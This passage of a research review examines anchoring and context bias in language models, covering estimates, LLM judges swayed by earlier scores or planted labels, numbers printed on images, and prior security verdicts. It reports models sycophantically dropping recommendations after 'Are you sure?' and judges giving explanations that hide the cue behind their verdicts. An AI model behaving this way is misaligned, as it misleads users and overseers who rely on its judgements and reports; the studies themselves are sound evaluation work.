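The evidence for this is weak. It comes from a separate regression for each model, and each regression includes a separate baseline for every question. A model's certainty on a question is the same whether the anchor is high or low, so the regressions can't distinguish the effect of certainty from any other difference between the questions.

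High anchors had a larger effect than low ones in all six models. The difference in total variation distance ranged from 0.023 to 0.128 and was statistically significant in four models. In the base models, at least 92% of the shifts went towards the anchor, whether it was high or low. In the instruction-tuned models, 78 to 86% of the shifts went towards a high anchor, but only 50 to 64% went towards a low one, which is not much better than chance.

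It is unclear whether models are generally more sensitive to high numbers. Owusu and Feldman took their anchors from experiments with people. The high and low anchors weren't equally far from the models' own estimates, and the analysis did not control for that distance. In the Gandhi question, the high anchor of 79 is one year from the correct answer and the low anchor of 64 is fourteen years away. If plausible numbers have more influence than implausible ones, a set of questions like this one would also make models appear more sensitive to high numbers.

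### Known facts and invented quantities

Bose tested gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model from 2025, on general-knowledge questions it could answer and on invented quantities nobody could know, such as figures for made-up commodities. The median anchoring index was 0.000 in every condition for the general-knowledge questions. For the invented quantities, it ranged from 0.90 to 1.01, so the model roughly repeated the anchor.

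Telling the model that it was in a study of anchoring made little difference. On the invented quantities, the index was 0.95 without this information and 1.01 with it. In Bose's conformity test, by contrast, the same model followed the majority only when the prompt named the experiment. Describing the model as skeptical and independent-minded lowered the index only slightly, to 0.90 when the prompt didn't name the anchoring study and 0.98 when it did.

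Because the model had no other information to use, Bose concludes only that it did not show the partial anchoring found in people. Human estimates typically have an anchoring index of about 0.49 because people combine the anchor with what they partly know. The experiment tested only one model and had no questions of intermediate difficulty. The 150 to 160 answers in each condition came from 20 runs of about eight questions.

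Other work supports the result for known facts. Bose notes that Pagliaro's study of eight models also found only weak anchoring on factual quantities.

### The same number from a random or a reliable source

Jhang's experiment from October and November 2026 tests newer models on 50 factual questions, 30 from SynAnchors and 20 new ones. The anchors are always wrong by a factor of 1.5, so if the correct answer is 300, they are 450 and 200. The prompt attributes them either to a random-number generator or to a reliable reference source.

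The table shows the average log anchoring index for each version, with 95% confidence intervals. The "answers known" column is based on only 20 preliminary estimates per model, made without an anchor, so it is a rough guide.

| Model | Answers known | Random source | Reliable source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 80% | −0.03 (−0.15 to 0.09) | 0.43 (0.30 to 0.56) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 70% | 0.02 (−0.07 to 0.10) | 0.49 (0.38 to 0.60) |
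| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | 85% | 0.04 (−0.05 to 0.19) | 0.22 (0.13 to 0.32) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | 80% | 0.03 (0.01 to 0.07) | 0.01 (−0.21 to 0.16) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 40% | 0.04 (−0.92 to 0.97) | −0.02 (−0.85 to 0.49) |
| Qwen3-8B | 15% | 0.95 (−0.20 to 2.24) | −0.37 (−1.40 to 0.44) |

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 hardly changed their answers after a random number, but their answers after the high "reliable" figure were 1.4 to 1.5 times those after the low one (indices of 0.43 and 0.49).

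The two models also seem to have given up some answers they had right. If they had ignored the reference figure whenever they knew the answer and copied it otherwise, their indices would have been about 0.2 and 0.3, well below what Jhang found. This estimate is rough because it assumes they knew 80% and 70% of the answers, as in the preliminary round, which used different questions. Trusting a reliable source over one's own memory can also be reasonable, but this source was always wrong by a factor of 1.5.

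Gemini 3.8 Flash followed the reference figure less, and at high effort it showed no clear sign of following it. More reasoning may have helped it keep to answers it had learned. However, Jhang collected part of the high-effort data later than the rest and did not set out to test this difference.

Qwen3-8B's index of 0.95 for random numbers is too imprecise to show that the model copied them almost completely. The confidence interval runs from below zero to more than 2, and the same model apparently moved away from the reliable source. A few extreme answers could explain both results. If the high-anchor answer to one question is 1,000 times the low-anchor answer, that question has an index of 8.5 and adds 0.17 to the average over 50 questions. Bose avoided this problem by using the median. The interval for gpt-oss-120b is also too wide to show whether the model followed random numbers.

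*AnchorBench* (Borjigin and colleagues, 2026) is a separate benchmark built around a similar distinction. According to Jhang, it compares plausible and irrelevant anchors across several ways of putting a number in a prompt.

### What strong models do when they don't know

Jhang had planned formal tests of whether each model's estimates follow random numbers, but dropped them for GPT-6.1 Sol and both Gemini settings because these models could already answer too many of the questions correctly. Jhang used Qwen3-8B only as a descriptive comparison. The tests on the remaining two models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and gpt-oss-120b, found no significant effect. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the upper end of the interval was just under 0.10, the smallest effect Jhang had decided in advance to treat as interesting.

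This is good evidence that Claude Sonnet 5.5 has little or no average anchoring effect on questions like these, but much weaker evidence about questions the model can't answer. If a model ignores anchors on the 80% of questions it can answer, an average index of 0.04 means an index of 0.20 on the remaining 20%.

For GPT-6.1 Sol, the interval for random numbers reaches 0.09. Under the same assumption, its index on the questions it doesn't know could still be as high as about 0.45, close to the typical human value. Only about ten of the experiment's 50 questions would be in this group. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the corresponding limit is about 0.3, based on roughly 15 questions.

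Trivia questions will probably become less useful for testing anchoring as models learn more facts. Huang and colleagues screened their questions to exclude answers that common models knew, but a year later strong models knew most of the answers in a set drawn largely from the same source. Harder trivia would help only for a while, and if the quantities are invented, the model has only the anchor to base its estimate on. A better test would use quantities that a model can reason about but can't have memorised, such as new, unpublished measurements. These estimates are also closer to the ones people want from a model, since a question with a known answer rarely needs an estimate.

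### Asking for five estimates

Averaging several guesses from the same person can improve accuracy, and Jhang tested whether a similar method reduces anchoring in models. The model gives five estimates in one response, each with a weight for how likely it is, and software calculates the weighted average. In an example from another part of the study, GPT-6.1 Sol estimated the chance that a keen birdwatcher both drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club. It gave 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with most of the weight on 1% and 2%, which produced a weighted average of 1.9%. Its estimate was 2% when it gave a single answer.

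For random numbers, Qwen3-8B's anchoring index fell from 0.946 to 0.338, while that of gpt-oss-120b rose from 0.039 to 0.197. Both changes could be due to chance, since their intervals include zero (−1.99 to 0.77 for Qwen3-8B and −0.79 to 1.10 for gpt-oss-120b).

The spread of the results changed more clearly. With five estimates, the interval around gpt-oss-120b's index narrowed from [−0.92, 0.97] to [0.03, 0.42]. The format may have revealed a modest anchoring effect that noisy answers had hidden, or it may have created one. Claude Sonnet 5.5's index fell by only 0.06, and the formal test showed no significant difference.

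Five estimates in one response are also less independent than five guesses made on different days, because the model produces each one with the anchor and its earlier estimates in the context. If the anchor has shifted the first estimate, the others may well shift the same way.

### Counts, prices and negotiations

Many practical tasks, such as counting the errors in a text, require a number that the model can't recall. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) tested error counting on four-sentence passages from essays in which an annotator had marked the errors. It found that a number stated in the prompt can shift a model's count and distort its score.

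The number was relevant, though. Unlike a number from a slot machine, it referred to the quantity the model had to report, and a user who states how many errors a passage contains may well know. The stated number was also the target for the count score, so a model could score well by repeating it without finding the errors.

In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) simulated price negotiations between models and instructed the sellers to use anchoring as a tactic. Anchoring influenced the models, as it does people, though Jhang's summary of the study notes that reasoning models were less affected. A seller's opening price can indicate what the seller will accept, so a buyer who ignored it completely would not necessarily negotiate better. The tactic is harmful when the price is arbitrary and the buyer still pays more because of it.

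In the smartwatch test from *Anchoring Bias in Generative AI*, each model recommended a launch price in a single answer. A longer conversation adds another risk, because the user can bring up a suggested price again after the model has given its own.

*Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations* (2026) found that this timing matters. When asked "Are you sure?" just once, Claude often replaced its recommendation with the suggested price, even when that price was implausible. ChatGPT revised its recommendations more cautiously. The original recommendations were confident and well justified, so a user would have had little warning that they could change so easily.

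The follow-up question, "Are you sure?", adds no new number or evidence about the product. The shift may be due as much to sycophancy as to anchoring, since the model could take the question as a sign that the user wants a different answer. An experimenter could separate the two by asking the question in conversations with a high suggested price, a low one and none. If the model changed its recommendation equally often in all three, but moved towards the suggested price when there was one, the question would explain the change, with the anchor affecting only its direction.

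## Judges that see an earlier score or verdict

A model judging a new essay has to work out the score from the text rather than recall it like a well-known fact, and an earlier score in the context can affect the result. In an experiment at the communications company Infobip, Kapetanovic and colleagues tested eight models from 2024 and 2025. The GPT-4.1 example described at the start, in which a piece of creative writing lost more than half a point, was a small part of that experiment.

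### Eight judges and 20 texts

The researchers had GPT-5.2, which was not one of the judges, write 20 texts: five summaries, five code reviews, five pieces of creative writing and five answers to factual questions. They asked for work that was "competent but not exceptional" and replaced any text that looked uniformly excellent or poor. Each judge then scored the same texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark, under three conditions:

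- No metadata: the judge sees only the task, the text and the scoring rules.
- Revision label: the prompt adds that the text is a revision.
- Full metadata: the prompt adds the revision label, an attempt number from 1 to 4, and an earlier score drawn at random from 0 to just under 4.

The earlier score was always below the pass mark because the experiment imitates a revision loop, where a text that passes doesn't come back for another round. The researchers made 100 calls for each combination of judge, text, condition and temperature, or 192,000 in total, of which 185,271 returned a usable score.

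The table compares full metadata with no metadata. The intervals come from resampling the 20 texts, for the reasons given earlier.

| Judge | Change in mean score | 95% interval | Change in acceptance rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.706 | −1.139 to −0.245 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −0.457 to −0.361 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −0.326 to −0.221 | −4.4 |
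| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.254 | −0.298 to −0.208 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.233 | −0.324 to −0.150 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.072 | −0.130 to −0.001 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.025 | −0.050 to −0.001 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.009 | −0.054 to 0.038 | +4.2 |

Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores on average, although the drop for Llama-3.3-70B was too small to matter. Llama-3.1-8B showed no detectable change. The wide interval for Claude Sonnet 4.5 means its scores fell much more on some texts than on others, so its average drop is a poor guide to the drop on any single text.

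Larger judges were not consistently less affected. Among the three Llama models, the smallest shifted most and the middle-sized one least, and the two largest shifts overall came from commercial models.

The fall in acceptance could compound in a real revision loop. A revised draft would return with the earlier low score attached, making another rejection more likely even if the new draft is good enough. Kapetanovic and colleagues did not run such a loop, so nobody knows how many extra rounds the attached score would cause.

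The effect was smallest for code reviews, where scores fell by 0.05 points on average, compared with 0.28 for creative writing, 0.32 for summaries and 0.34 for factual answers. This is weak evidence that judgements of code are less affected, because each category had only five texts and results differed widely between judges.

The top of the scale can't fully explain the lower scores. Texts already close to 5 have little room to rise, but scores also fell when the researchers looked only at the 60 pairs of judge and text that averaged between 3.0 and 4.5 without metadata. Scores dropped in 50 of these pairs, and the average change across all 60 was a fall of 0.23 points.

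### Does the value of the earlier score matter?

In the token-probability test on the piece of creative writing described at the start, GPT-4.1 was almost equally likely to begin its score with a "4" whatever the earlier score was. Kapetanovic and colleagues describe this pattern as threshold-like, meaning that adding the metadata changes the score but the value of the earlier score hardly matters.

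However, the first digit is a coarse measure because GPT-4.1 could give decimals. A judge that answered 4.1 after seeing a score of 1.0 and 4.7 after seeing 3.9 would put all its probability on "4" as the first digit in both cases.

In their own test of remedies, however, the drop in GPT-4.1's score for a summary about relativity seems to come mostly from the value of the earlier score, and little from the mere presence of the metadata. The new score rose by about 0.27 for each extra point in the earlier score, or nearly 0.8 points between earlier scores of 1.0 and 3.9. On the fitted line, the summary gets about 4.2 after an earlier score of 3.9, almost the same as the 4.25 it received without metadata.

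The same token test on three Llama models adds little support for a threshold. For Llama-3.2-3B, the mean score fell by 0.12 and the probability of "4" fell from 0.995 to 0.977. The two larger models barely reacted to the metadata, so their results don't show whether its value matters.

The two GPT-4.1 texts could both be typical of some larger group of texts, or either could be unusual. To find out, researchers would need to run the same test on many texts and record the full score as well as its first digit.

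### What else could have lowered the scores

The drop cannot be attributed to the earlier score alone, because the judge also saw the attempt number and there was no matching block with an unrelated number. A judge might, for example, mark down a text simply because it is on its fourth attempt.

All the earlier scores in the experiment were below the system's pass mark of 4, so each one also indicated that the text had failed. It is therefore unclear whether the judges were drawn towards the number or became stricter with work that had already failed. Testing earlier scores above the pass mark would help to separate these explanations, because a judge that follows the number should then score a middling text higher than it does without metadata.

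The result is just as important for someone who runs a revision loop, since real loops tend to pass on the same bundle of information. But the bundling limits what we can learn from the experiment about anchoring itself. The claim in the paper's abstract that prior scores shift ratings "toward their values" is stronger than the design supports.

### A warning and chain of thought on one summary

Kapetanovic and colleagues tried two changes to the prompt on the relativity summary, using GPT-4.1 at temperature 0. In one, they told the judge to disregard earlier scores, attempt numbers and revision metadata. In the other, they asked for chain of thought, with the judge assessing each criterion separately and citing evidence before giving a score.

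| Prompt | Score without metadata | Score with metadata | Change | Rise in new score per point of earlier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 | 0.27 |
| Warning | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 | −0.01 |
| Chain of thought | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 | 0.51 |

Neither chain of thought nor the warning reduced the drop in score. Chain of thought increased the drop by about half, nearly doubled the influence of the earlier score's value, and used 18% more tokens. The warning removed the influence of the value, but the score still fell by almost the same amount as with the original prompt.

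The warning also made the judge more generous, raising the score without metadata by a quarter of a point. This partly explains why, with the warning, the average stayed above the pass mark even when the metadata was present. Looking only at acceptance might therefore overstate how well the warning countered the metadata.

### Wrong labels on real messages

The researchers also tested GPT-4.1 on 441 messages from a system that checks whether messaging campaigns follow the rules. Human reviewers had labelled each message as compliant, drifting or prohibited. An older classifier, based on Llama-3-8B, had labelled 222 wrongly and 219 correctly.

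GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of the classifier's 222 errors when it saw no metadata and 23.0% when it saw only a revision label. This fell to 11.3% when the metadata included the classifier's wrong label.

The researchers planted a wrong label in the metadata of the 219 messages that the classifier had got right. GPT-4.1's accuracy on these messages fell from 76.3% without metadata to 68.5%. It switched to the planted label on 17 of the 167 messages it had labelled correctly without metadata.

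The next table puts both groups together, with the two remedies. The counts follow from the published percentages.

| Prompt | Metadata | Right on the classifier's 222 errors | Right on its 219 correct labels | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 48 | 167 | 48.8% |
| Original | Wrong label | 25 | 150 | 39.7% |
| Warning | None | 66 | 163 | 51.9% |
| Warning | Wrong label | 50 | 163 | 48.3% |
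| Chain of thought | None | 82 | 149 | 52.4% |
| Chain of thought | Wrong label | 50 | 137 | 42.4% |

The warning worked much better here than on the summary. It prevented any net loss of accuracy on the 219 messages, and only seven correct answers switched to the planted label. On the classifier's errors, it reduced the number of lost corrections from 23 to 16. Chain of thought made GPT-4.1 better at spotting errors when it saw no label, but most of that gain disappeared when the prompt included the wrong label.

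The warning may have had mixed results because it removes the influence of a particular score or label but leaves a more general effect of the metadata. On the summary, the value of the earlier score stopped mattering, but the overall drop remained. A general tendency towards strictness would lower a score out of 5, but would be less likely to lead the model to the particular wrong label the researchers had planted. This explanation is speculative and based on two tasks and one model.

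The harm from showing a judge the earlier label is less clear than these figures suggest. Without metadata, GPT-4.1 was right on 48.8% of the messages and the old classifier on 49.7%. It is reasonable for a judge to give the earlier label some weight when the judge is no more accurate than the system it is checking.

The experiment could measure only the harm from showing the judge the earlier label, because every label in the metadata was wrong. In the real system, the 219 correct labels would have appeared unchanged and might have helped. If they had raised GPT-4.1's score on those messages from 167 to at least 190, the gain would have offset the 23 lost corrections. The data do show that a judge given the earlier label is a poor independent check on it.

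### Numbers printed on images

A judge can also see an earlier score in the item it is rating. *Don't Look at the Numbers* tested this by having six small vision models, with 4 or 8 billion parameters, rate the visual appeal of 700 street photographs from 14 cities on a scale from 0 to 10. Each photograph appeared in six versions, each printed with the text "Rate this image as X/10", where X was 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10.

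The printed number accounted for between 18% and 77% of the variation in the scores, depending on the model. It shifted scores by an average of 0.63 points for the least affected model, Gemma-4-E4B, and 2.42 points for the most affected, Qwen3-VL-8B. When Qwen3-VL-8B answered without first analysing the image, it copied the printed 2, 4, 6 or 8 every time. Asking for step-by-step analysis did not remove the effect.

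The percentages depend partly on the choice of images. If the photographs are similar in appeal, their scores would vary little without the printed number, so the number will account for a larger share of the variation. The average shift in points is easier to interpret.

"Rate this image as 8/10" is also an instruction, so a model that answers 8 may just be following it. Tests of other wordings on three of the models suggest that this isn't the full explanation. "Score: X/10", which isn't an instruction, had the strongest effect, and "Another person rated this X/10" was generally the weakest of the four. All the wordings generally worked, but a bare "X/10" had no significant effect on Gemma-4-E4B.

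For comparison, the study also had Qwen3-VL-4B rate blurred and compressed versions of the same photographs. The printed numbers moved its scores by 2.09 points on average, and the image damage moved them by 0.85. The paper therefore states that anchoring outweighs severe degradation by a factor of 2.5, but the 0.85 averages over mild and severe damage. The heaviest blur, which left the images nearly unrecognisable, lowered scores by 2.15 points, about as much as the printed numbers moved them on average.

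### Earlier verdicts on code

Programs that use a language model to look for security flaws often pass it the results of other checks. Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, tested whether those results sway the model. They gave eight models, released between late 2024 and early 2026, pieces of C and C++ code with a sentence saying that an automated security analysis had marked the code SAFE or VULNERABLE. A milder version said only that the code had or had not passed its security checks.

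The test set contained 435 vulnerable pieces of code and a harmless counterpart for each, and every piece appeared with each verdict. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more of the code each model flagged after the unfavourable verdict than after the favourable one.

| Model | Vulnerable code, SAFE/VULNERABLE | Harmless code, SAFE/VULNERABLE | Vulnerable code, passed/did not pass |
|---|---|---|---|
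| Llama 3.3 | +40.9 | +44.6 | +20.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +28.1 | +32.4 | +10.1 |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | +27.7 | +24.4 | +9.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +25.4 | +20.3 | +16.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +9.2 | +9.3 | +9.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +4.3 | +5.3 | +7.8 |
| GPT 5.2 | −9.3 | −10.9 | −0.5 |
| Mistral Small 3 | −9.4 | −13.5 | +21.6 |

Six models moved towards the earlier verdict with both wordings. GPT 5.2 moved away from the explicit verdict. It flagged about 9 percentage points less of the vulnerable code when the prompt included the word VULNERABLE than with a neutral prompt, while SAFE made almost no difference. Its response to the milder wording was too small to distinguish from chance. Mistral Small 3 moved away from the explicit verdict and towards the milder one. The directions were the same on separate sets of Java and Python code, so these reversals are unlikely to be due to chance in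 one dataset. Because of the reversals, an average over models would understate how much the verdict affects some of them.

A favourable verdict is more worrying for security than an unfavourable one because it can lead a model to miss a real flaw. Compared with the neutral prompt, an explicit SAFE lowered the share of flaws found by 18 percentage points for Qwen3 Coder Next and 12 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. With "passed", the reductions were only 5 and 2 points, respectively.

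Shahriar and colleagues considered whether the models were sensibly treating the verdict as a reason to look more closely. Closer inspection should find more flaws in vulnerable code without raising more false alarms. But the table shows that false alarms rose about as much as detections, so the models had become more willing to flag code of any kind.

That is good evidence against closer inspection as the explanation, but it doesn't show that the models were wrong to use the verdict. Only about half of the code they flagged was vulnerable, roughly the same as if they had flagged code from this set at random. A reviewer who can't tell vulnerable code from safe code would also flag more of both after hearing that a scanner had found a problem. The verdict carried no information in this experiment, but the models couldn't have known that from the prompt.

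The verdict had more influence when the flaw was harder to see. With the explicit wording, the average shift was 20 points for flaws that can be found only by following the program's logic, such as a possible division by zero, and 13 points for those with a recognisable pattern, such as freeing the same memory twice. This fits Owusu and Feldman's finding that models resist an anchor better when they are more certain of the answer. It also suggests that the weak effect on code reviews in the Infobip experiment was specific to those five texts.

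### Labels that name the author

A label can change a model's judgement even if it contains no verdict. Shahriar and colleagues also told the models that the code came from either a principal security engineer who had worked on Google's Project Zero or a newly hired junior developer. The share of flaws that the five open-weight models found was 13 to 24 points lower when the code was attributed to the engineer.

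Claude Sonnet 4.6 seemed unaffected on average, with a difference of less than one point. But 12 vulnerable pieces of code passed as safe only under the engineer's name, and 15 only under the junior developer's. These changes mostly cancel out in the average, though some may be ordinary variation between calls.

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models*, tested how source labels affect models' agreement with statements about 24 contested topics. Four models (o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) each wrote 50 statements per topic. Each model then rated its agreement with all 4,800 statements, once without a source and once with each of nine labels, such as "a person", "a person from China" or the name of a model, for a total of 192,000 ratings.

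When the statements had no named source, average agreement was above 90% for every pairing of author and judge. Attributing them to a person from China lowered agreement in all four models. DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, had the largest drop, at 6 percentage points across all topics. On politics and international relations, agreement fell by 24 points for DeepSeek Reasoner, 14 for Grok 2, 5 for Mistral (not statistically significant) and 3 for o3-mini.

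Much larger figures from the study also circulate, including the fall from 95% to 15% that Kapetanovic and colleagues cite. That fall was in DeepSeek Reasoner's agreement with a single statement supporting Ukraine. The result is real but not typical, and the same label slightly raised the model's agreement on the war in Gaza.

Germani and Spitale think the models judged each statement from the viewpoint they expected its author to hold. For example, when a statement in favour of Taiwan's independence carried the Chinese label, DeepSeek Reasoner's explanation for its rating was that the statement conflicted with the One-China principle, which a Chinese person would be expected to support. Grok 2 responded similarly to a statement in favour of public healthcare with an American label, rating it 0% instead of 95%.

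If so, the label led the model to rate whether the statement suited its supposed author, when the user wanted to know whether the model agreed with the content. This is a different problem from an earlier score pulling a rating up or down. Asking about a more clearly defined quality, such as whether the argument is logically valid, might make it less likely.

The study also compared texts labelled as written by a person or by an LLM, and found much smaller differences. The label "an LLM" lowered agreement by 0.3 to 0.9 points in three of the models, but "a person" also lowered it slightly in those models, and in o3-mini both labels raised it. In the University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, Spitale says the result suggests "a built-in distrust of machine-generated content". With so many ratings, though, differences this small can be statistically significant without mattering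 much in practice.

### Explanations that follow the cue

DeepSeek Reasoner's explanations mentioned the label, but *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) suggests that judges don't do this regularly enough for users to rely on their explanations to detect bias. Its experiments asked judges, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-235B, to choose between two answers, and added cues about a text's source, date or social standing to the prompts. The judges often changed their verdicts and almost never mentioned the cue. Verdicts shifted more on creative writing than on factual explanations.

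*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) examined whether the explanation itself changes to suit a label. In most of the tests, five small open-weight judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters compared two summaries that one language model had written as paraphrases of each other. One prompt attributed one summary to a language model and the other to a traditional summarising program, and a second prompt reversed the labels. Other prompts had no labels or carried a credible but meaningless badge.

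When the labels were in their original order, every verdict that changed moved in the direction the labels favoured, but almost none did after the researchers swapped the labels. If the labels had caused the first result, swapping them should have reversed the verdicts, so something else about adding a label may be responsible. The measure is also only the share of changed verdicts that followed the label, so it can reach 100% even if very few verdicts changed.

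The results for explanations are no firmer. When swapped labels left the verdict unchanged, Tapwal and colleagues compared the judge's new explanation with the one it had given without labels. They measured the distance between the explanations' embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was between 0.75 and 0.81, which they interpret as substantial rewriting. But on their scale, 0.5 already means that two texts have nothing in common, and higher values mean that their embeddings point in opposite directions. That would be strange for two explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries, so the figure may reflect a measurement problem.

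They also checked whether each explanation was closer in meaning to a description of the favoured label or of the other one. On this measure, 1 means every explanation matched the favoured label and 0.5 means an even split. The highest average was 0.43, for Mistral-7B, and three of the five judges scored 0.10 or less. These scores can't show that the labels shaped the wording without the same measurement for explanations written when no label was present.

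The clearest effect came from correcting the labels after the judges had given their verdicts. The judges then changed their verdicts 76 to 85% of the time. But the researchers didn't test asking again without a correction, and the pricing experiment described earlier found that merely asking "Are you sure?" can make a model change its answer.

Tapwal and colleagues also tested a remedy called Proof-Before-Preference. The judge first writes notes on each summary with quotations as evidence, then scores each summary using only those notes, and finally ranks the two. With this method, the judges changed their verdicts after the correction only 5 to 22% of the time.

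Part of the improvement comes from the judges declaring more ties. With the ordinary prompt, they almost never declared one, even though the summaries were paraphrases and a tie was the right answer. With evidence first, they declared a tie in 82 to 94% of cases, and a judge that has settled on a tie is less likely to switch. These results don't show whether the method helps when one summary is better.

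A less strict prompt, which only listed the criteria to consider, did worse than the ordinary prompt on one test. When the researchers padded one summary with redundant text or made its tone more confident, 8 to 14% of verdicts moved towards the altered summary, compared with 4 to 11% under the ordinary prompt and no more than 2% under evidence first. The study gives no confidence intervals, so it is uncertain whether the ordinary prompt is better than the criteria-based one, but evidence first did best with all five judges.

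### A model's own earlier answer

In a conversation, the context also includes the model's previous answers, so a model that has already said yes may be less likely to say no when the facts change. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tests this with logic puzzles about invented things, so that models can't rely on facts they have learned.

In a simplified version of one puzzle, kitylus normally glow and Atool is a kitylu. The model must answer whether Atool glows, and the correct answer is yes. A later message adds a fact and repeats the question. If the new fact is that Atool is an exception to the rule, the correct answer becomes no. The test compares a model's accuracy after messages that support its earlier yes with its accuracy after messages that overturn it.

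GPT-5.1 showed the largest difference. In puzzles built on general rules with exceptions, it was correct after only 3.5% of the messages that should have changed its "yes" answer, about 94 percentage points below its accuracy after supporting messages. In puzzles about what members of a category inherit from it, the difference was 25 points. For Gemma-4-31B, the differences on these two kinds of puzzle were 9 and 25 points respectively, so the size of the difference depends heavily on both the model and the task.

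Some models gave contradictory answers to two questions about the same message. In 95% of cases, GPT-5-mini correctly answered that the new fact weakened the conclusion, but it revised the conclusion in only 20%. The model seems to keep its answer even when it correctly assesses the evidence.

The order of the questions matters, though. Sadhu and colleagues normally asked for the conclusion first and the effect of the new fact second. When they reversed the order for five other models, four became much worse at recognising the effect. Gemma-4-31B, for example, fell from 97% to 26%. The ability to describe the evidence correctly therefore depended on the model having just given its conclusion.

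Reasoning before answering made a large difference for Qwen3-32B, which the researchers tested with its thinking mode on and off. On the puzzles with exceptions, the gap between supporting and overturning messages was 67 points without thinking and 1 point with it. In conversations where the correct answer changed, the model kept its initial answer 48% of the time without thinking and 3% with it. Reasoning does not always prevent a large gap, since GPT-5-mini also reasons before it answers and had a gap of 67 points on these puzzles.

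Sadhu and colleagues call the pattern confirmation bias, but their design can't show that the earlier answer causes it. A supporting message leaves the correct answer at yes, while an overturning one requires the model to apply an exception. A model that handles exceptions badly would show the same gap even if it had never answered before. The study lacks a control that gives the model all the same facts in a single prompt, without its earlier answer. If the model still answers yes, the error comes from its reasoning about exceptions. If it answers no, the earlier answer caused the error.

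## Judges that rate several items together

Developers often have an LLM judge rate several items in one call, so that it reads the instructions and scoring rules only once. Earlier items and their scores then become context for later ones. In the most direct tests, judges usually rated an item lower when it followed good ones. But when a judge scores several qualities of the same item, the scores tend to rise or fall together.

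### Strong and weak openings

The 2024 experiment by Chen and colleagues is still the most direct test of threshold priming in language models. It used ten queries from a public collection of search results, in which human assessors had graded passages from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (an exact answer). In each of 20 trials per query, the researchers drew grade 2 passages at random and placed them at the end of two batches, one that opened with grade 3 passages and one that opened with grade 0 passages. The model graded every passage in a batch in a single reply.

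For the query "how long is life cycle of flea", GPT-4 read two batches that ended with the same four passages of grade 2, which are partial answers. The strong batch opened with four passages that contained an exact answer, and the weak batch opened with four irrelevant ones. GPT-4 gave the last four passages an average grade of 0.875 in the strong batch and 1.738 in the weak one. Under the scoring rules, a 1 means that a passage seems related to the query but does not answer it, so after the strong opening GPT-4 graded partial answers, on average, about as low as passages with no answer.

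The table shows the average grade after a strong opening minus the average after a weak one, calculated from the results for the ten queries. A negative number is a contrast effect. (The paper calls its strongest model both GPT-4 and GPT-4o.)

| Model | 4 opening, 4 later passages | 4 opening, 8 later | 8 opening, 8 later |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −0.49 | −0.38 | −0.56 |
| GPT-4 | −0.59 | −0.50 | −0.77 |
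| Llama-2-13B | −0.39 | −0.17 | −0.13 |
| Llama-2-70B | −0.39 | −0.02 | +0.05 |

The effect was large for the two GPT models at every batch length, but not for every query. For the query about Medicare's definition of mechanical ventilation, GPT-4 gave slightly higher grades after the strong opening at the two shorter batch lengths.

With Llama-2-70B, the effect disappeared in longer batches. Chen and colleagues also report that it reversed in the longest ones (p = 0.049), but the evidence for a general reversal is weak, and it is safer to conclude that the direction depended on the query. Grades were significantly higher after the strong opening for five of the ten queries and significantly lower for two. The average difference was +0.05, with a standard error of about 0.09 when the ten queries are treated as the sample.

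The design also can't show which opening caused the difference, because no batch began with middling passages or with the test passages themselves. In the longest batches, GPT-4's grades averaged 2.06 after a weak opening and 1.29 after a strong one. The first average is closer to the human grade of 2, but the weak opening could still have affected it, since GPT-4 may normally grade more strictly than humans and the irrelevant passages may have raised its grades.

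### Contrast in newer judges

Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, found contrast in three more recent models: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model read the same 30 research proposals in 200 random orders, with all 30 in one context, and accepted or rejected them one after another. Gemini accepted 73.0% of proposals right after a rejection and 66.6% right after an acceptance, a difference of 6.4 percentage points (95% interval 3.9 to 8.9).

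Part of this gap arises because every batch contains the same 30 proposals. Once the judge has accepted one, the remaining proposals are slightly weaker on average. If Gemini had given each proposal the same verdict every time, this alone would have produced a gap of 1 in 29, or 3.4 points.

Li and Ding's main analysis avoids the problem by estimating the quality of each proposal separately, and it allows the judge to be stricter in some batches than in others. All three judges were still less likely to accept a proposal right after accepting one. Only the last verdict affected Gemini's decisions, while each of the last three affected Claude Haiku 4.5's. The fitted models also predicted new data well. In 100 further batches, 34 of 36 observed frequencies, such as how often an acceptance followed a rejection, fell within the 95% prediction intervals.

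The proposals were in random order, so a coincidence in their arrangement is unlikely to explain the result. But the experiment can't separate the effect of the previous proposal's text from the effect of the verdict on it. A judge might compare each proposal with the one before it, or it might tend to balance its verdicts whatever the proposals contain.

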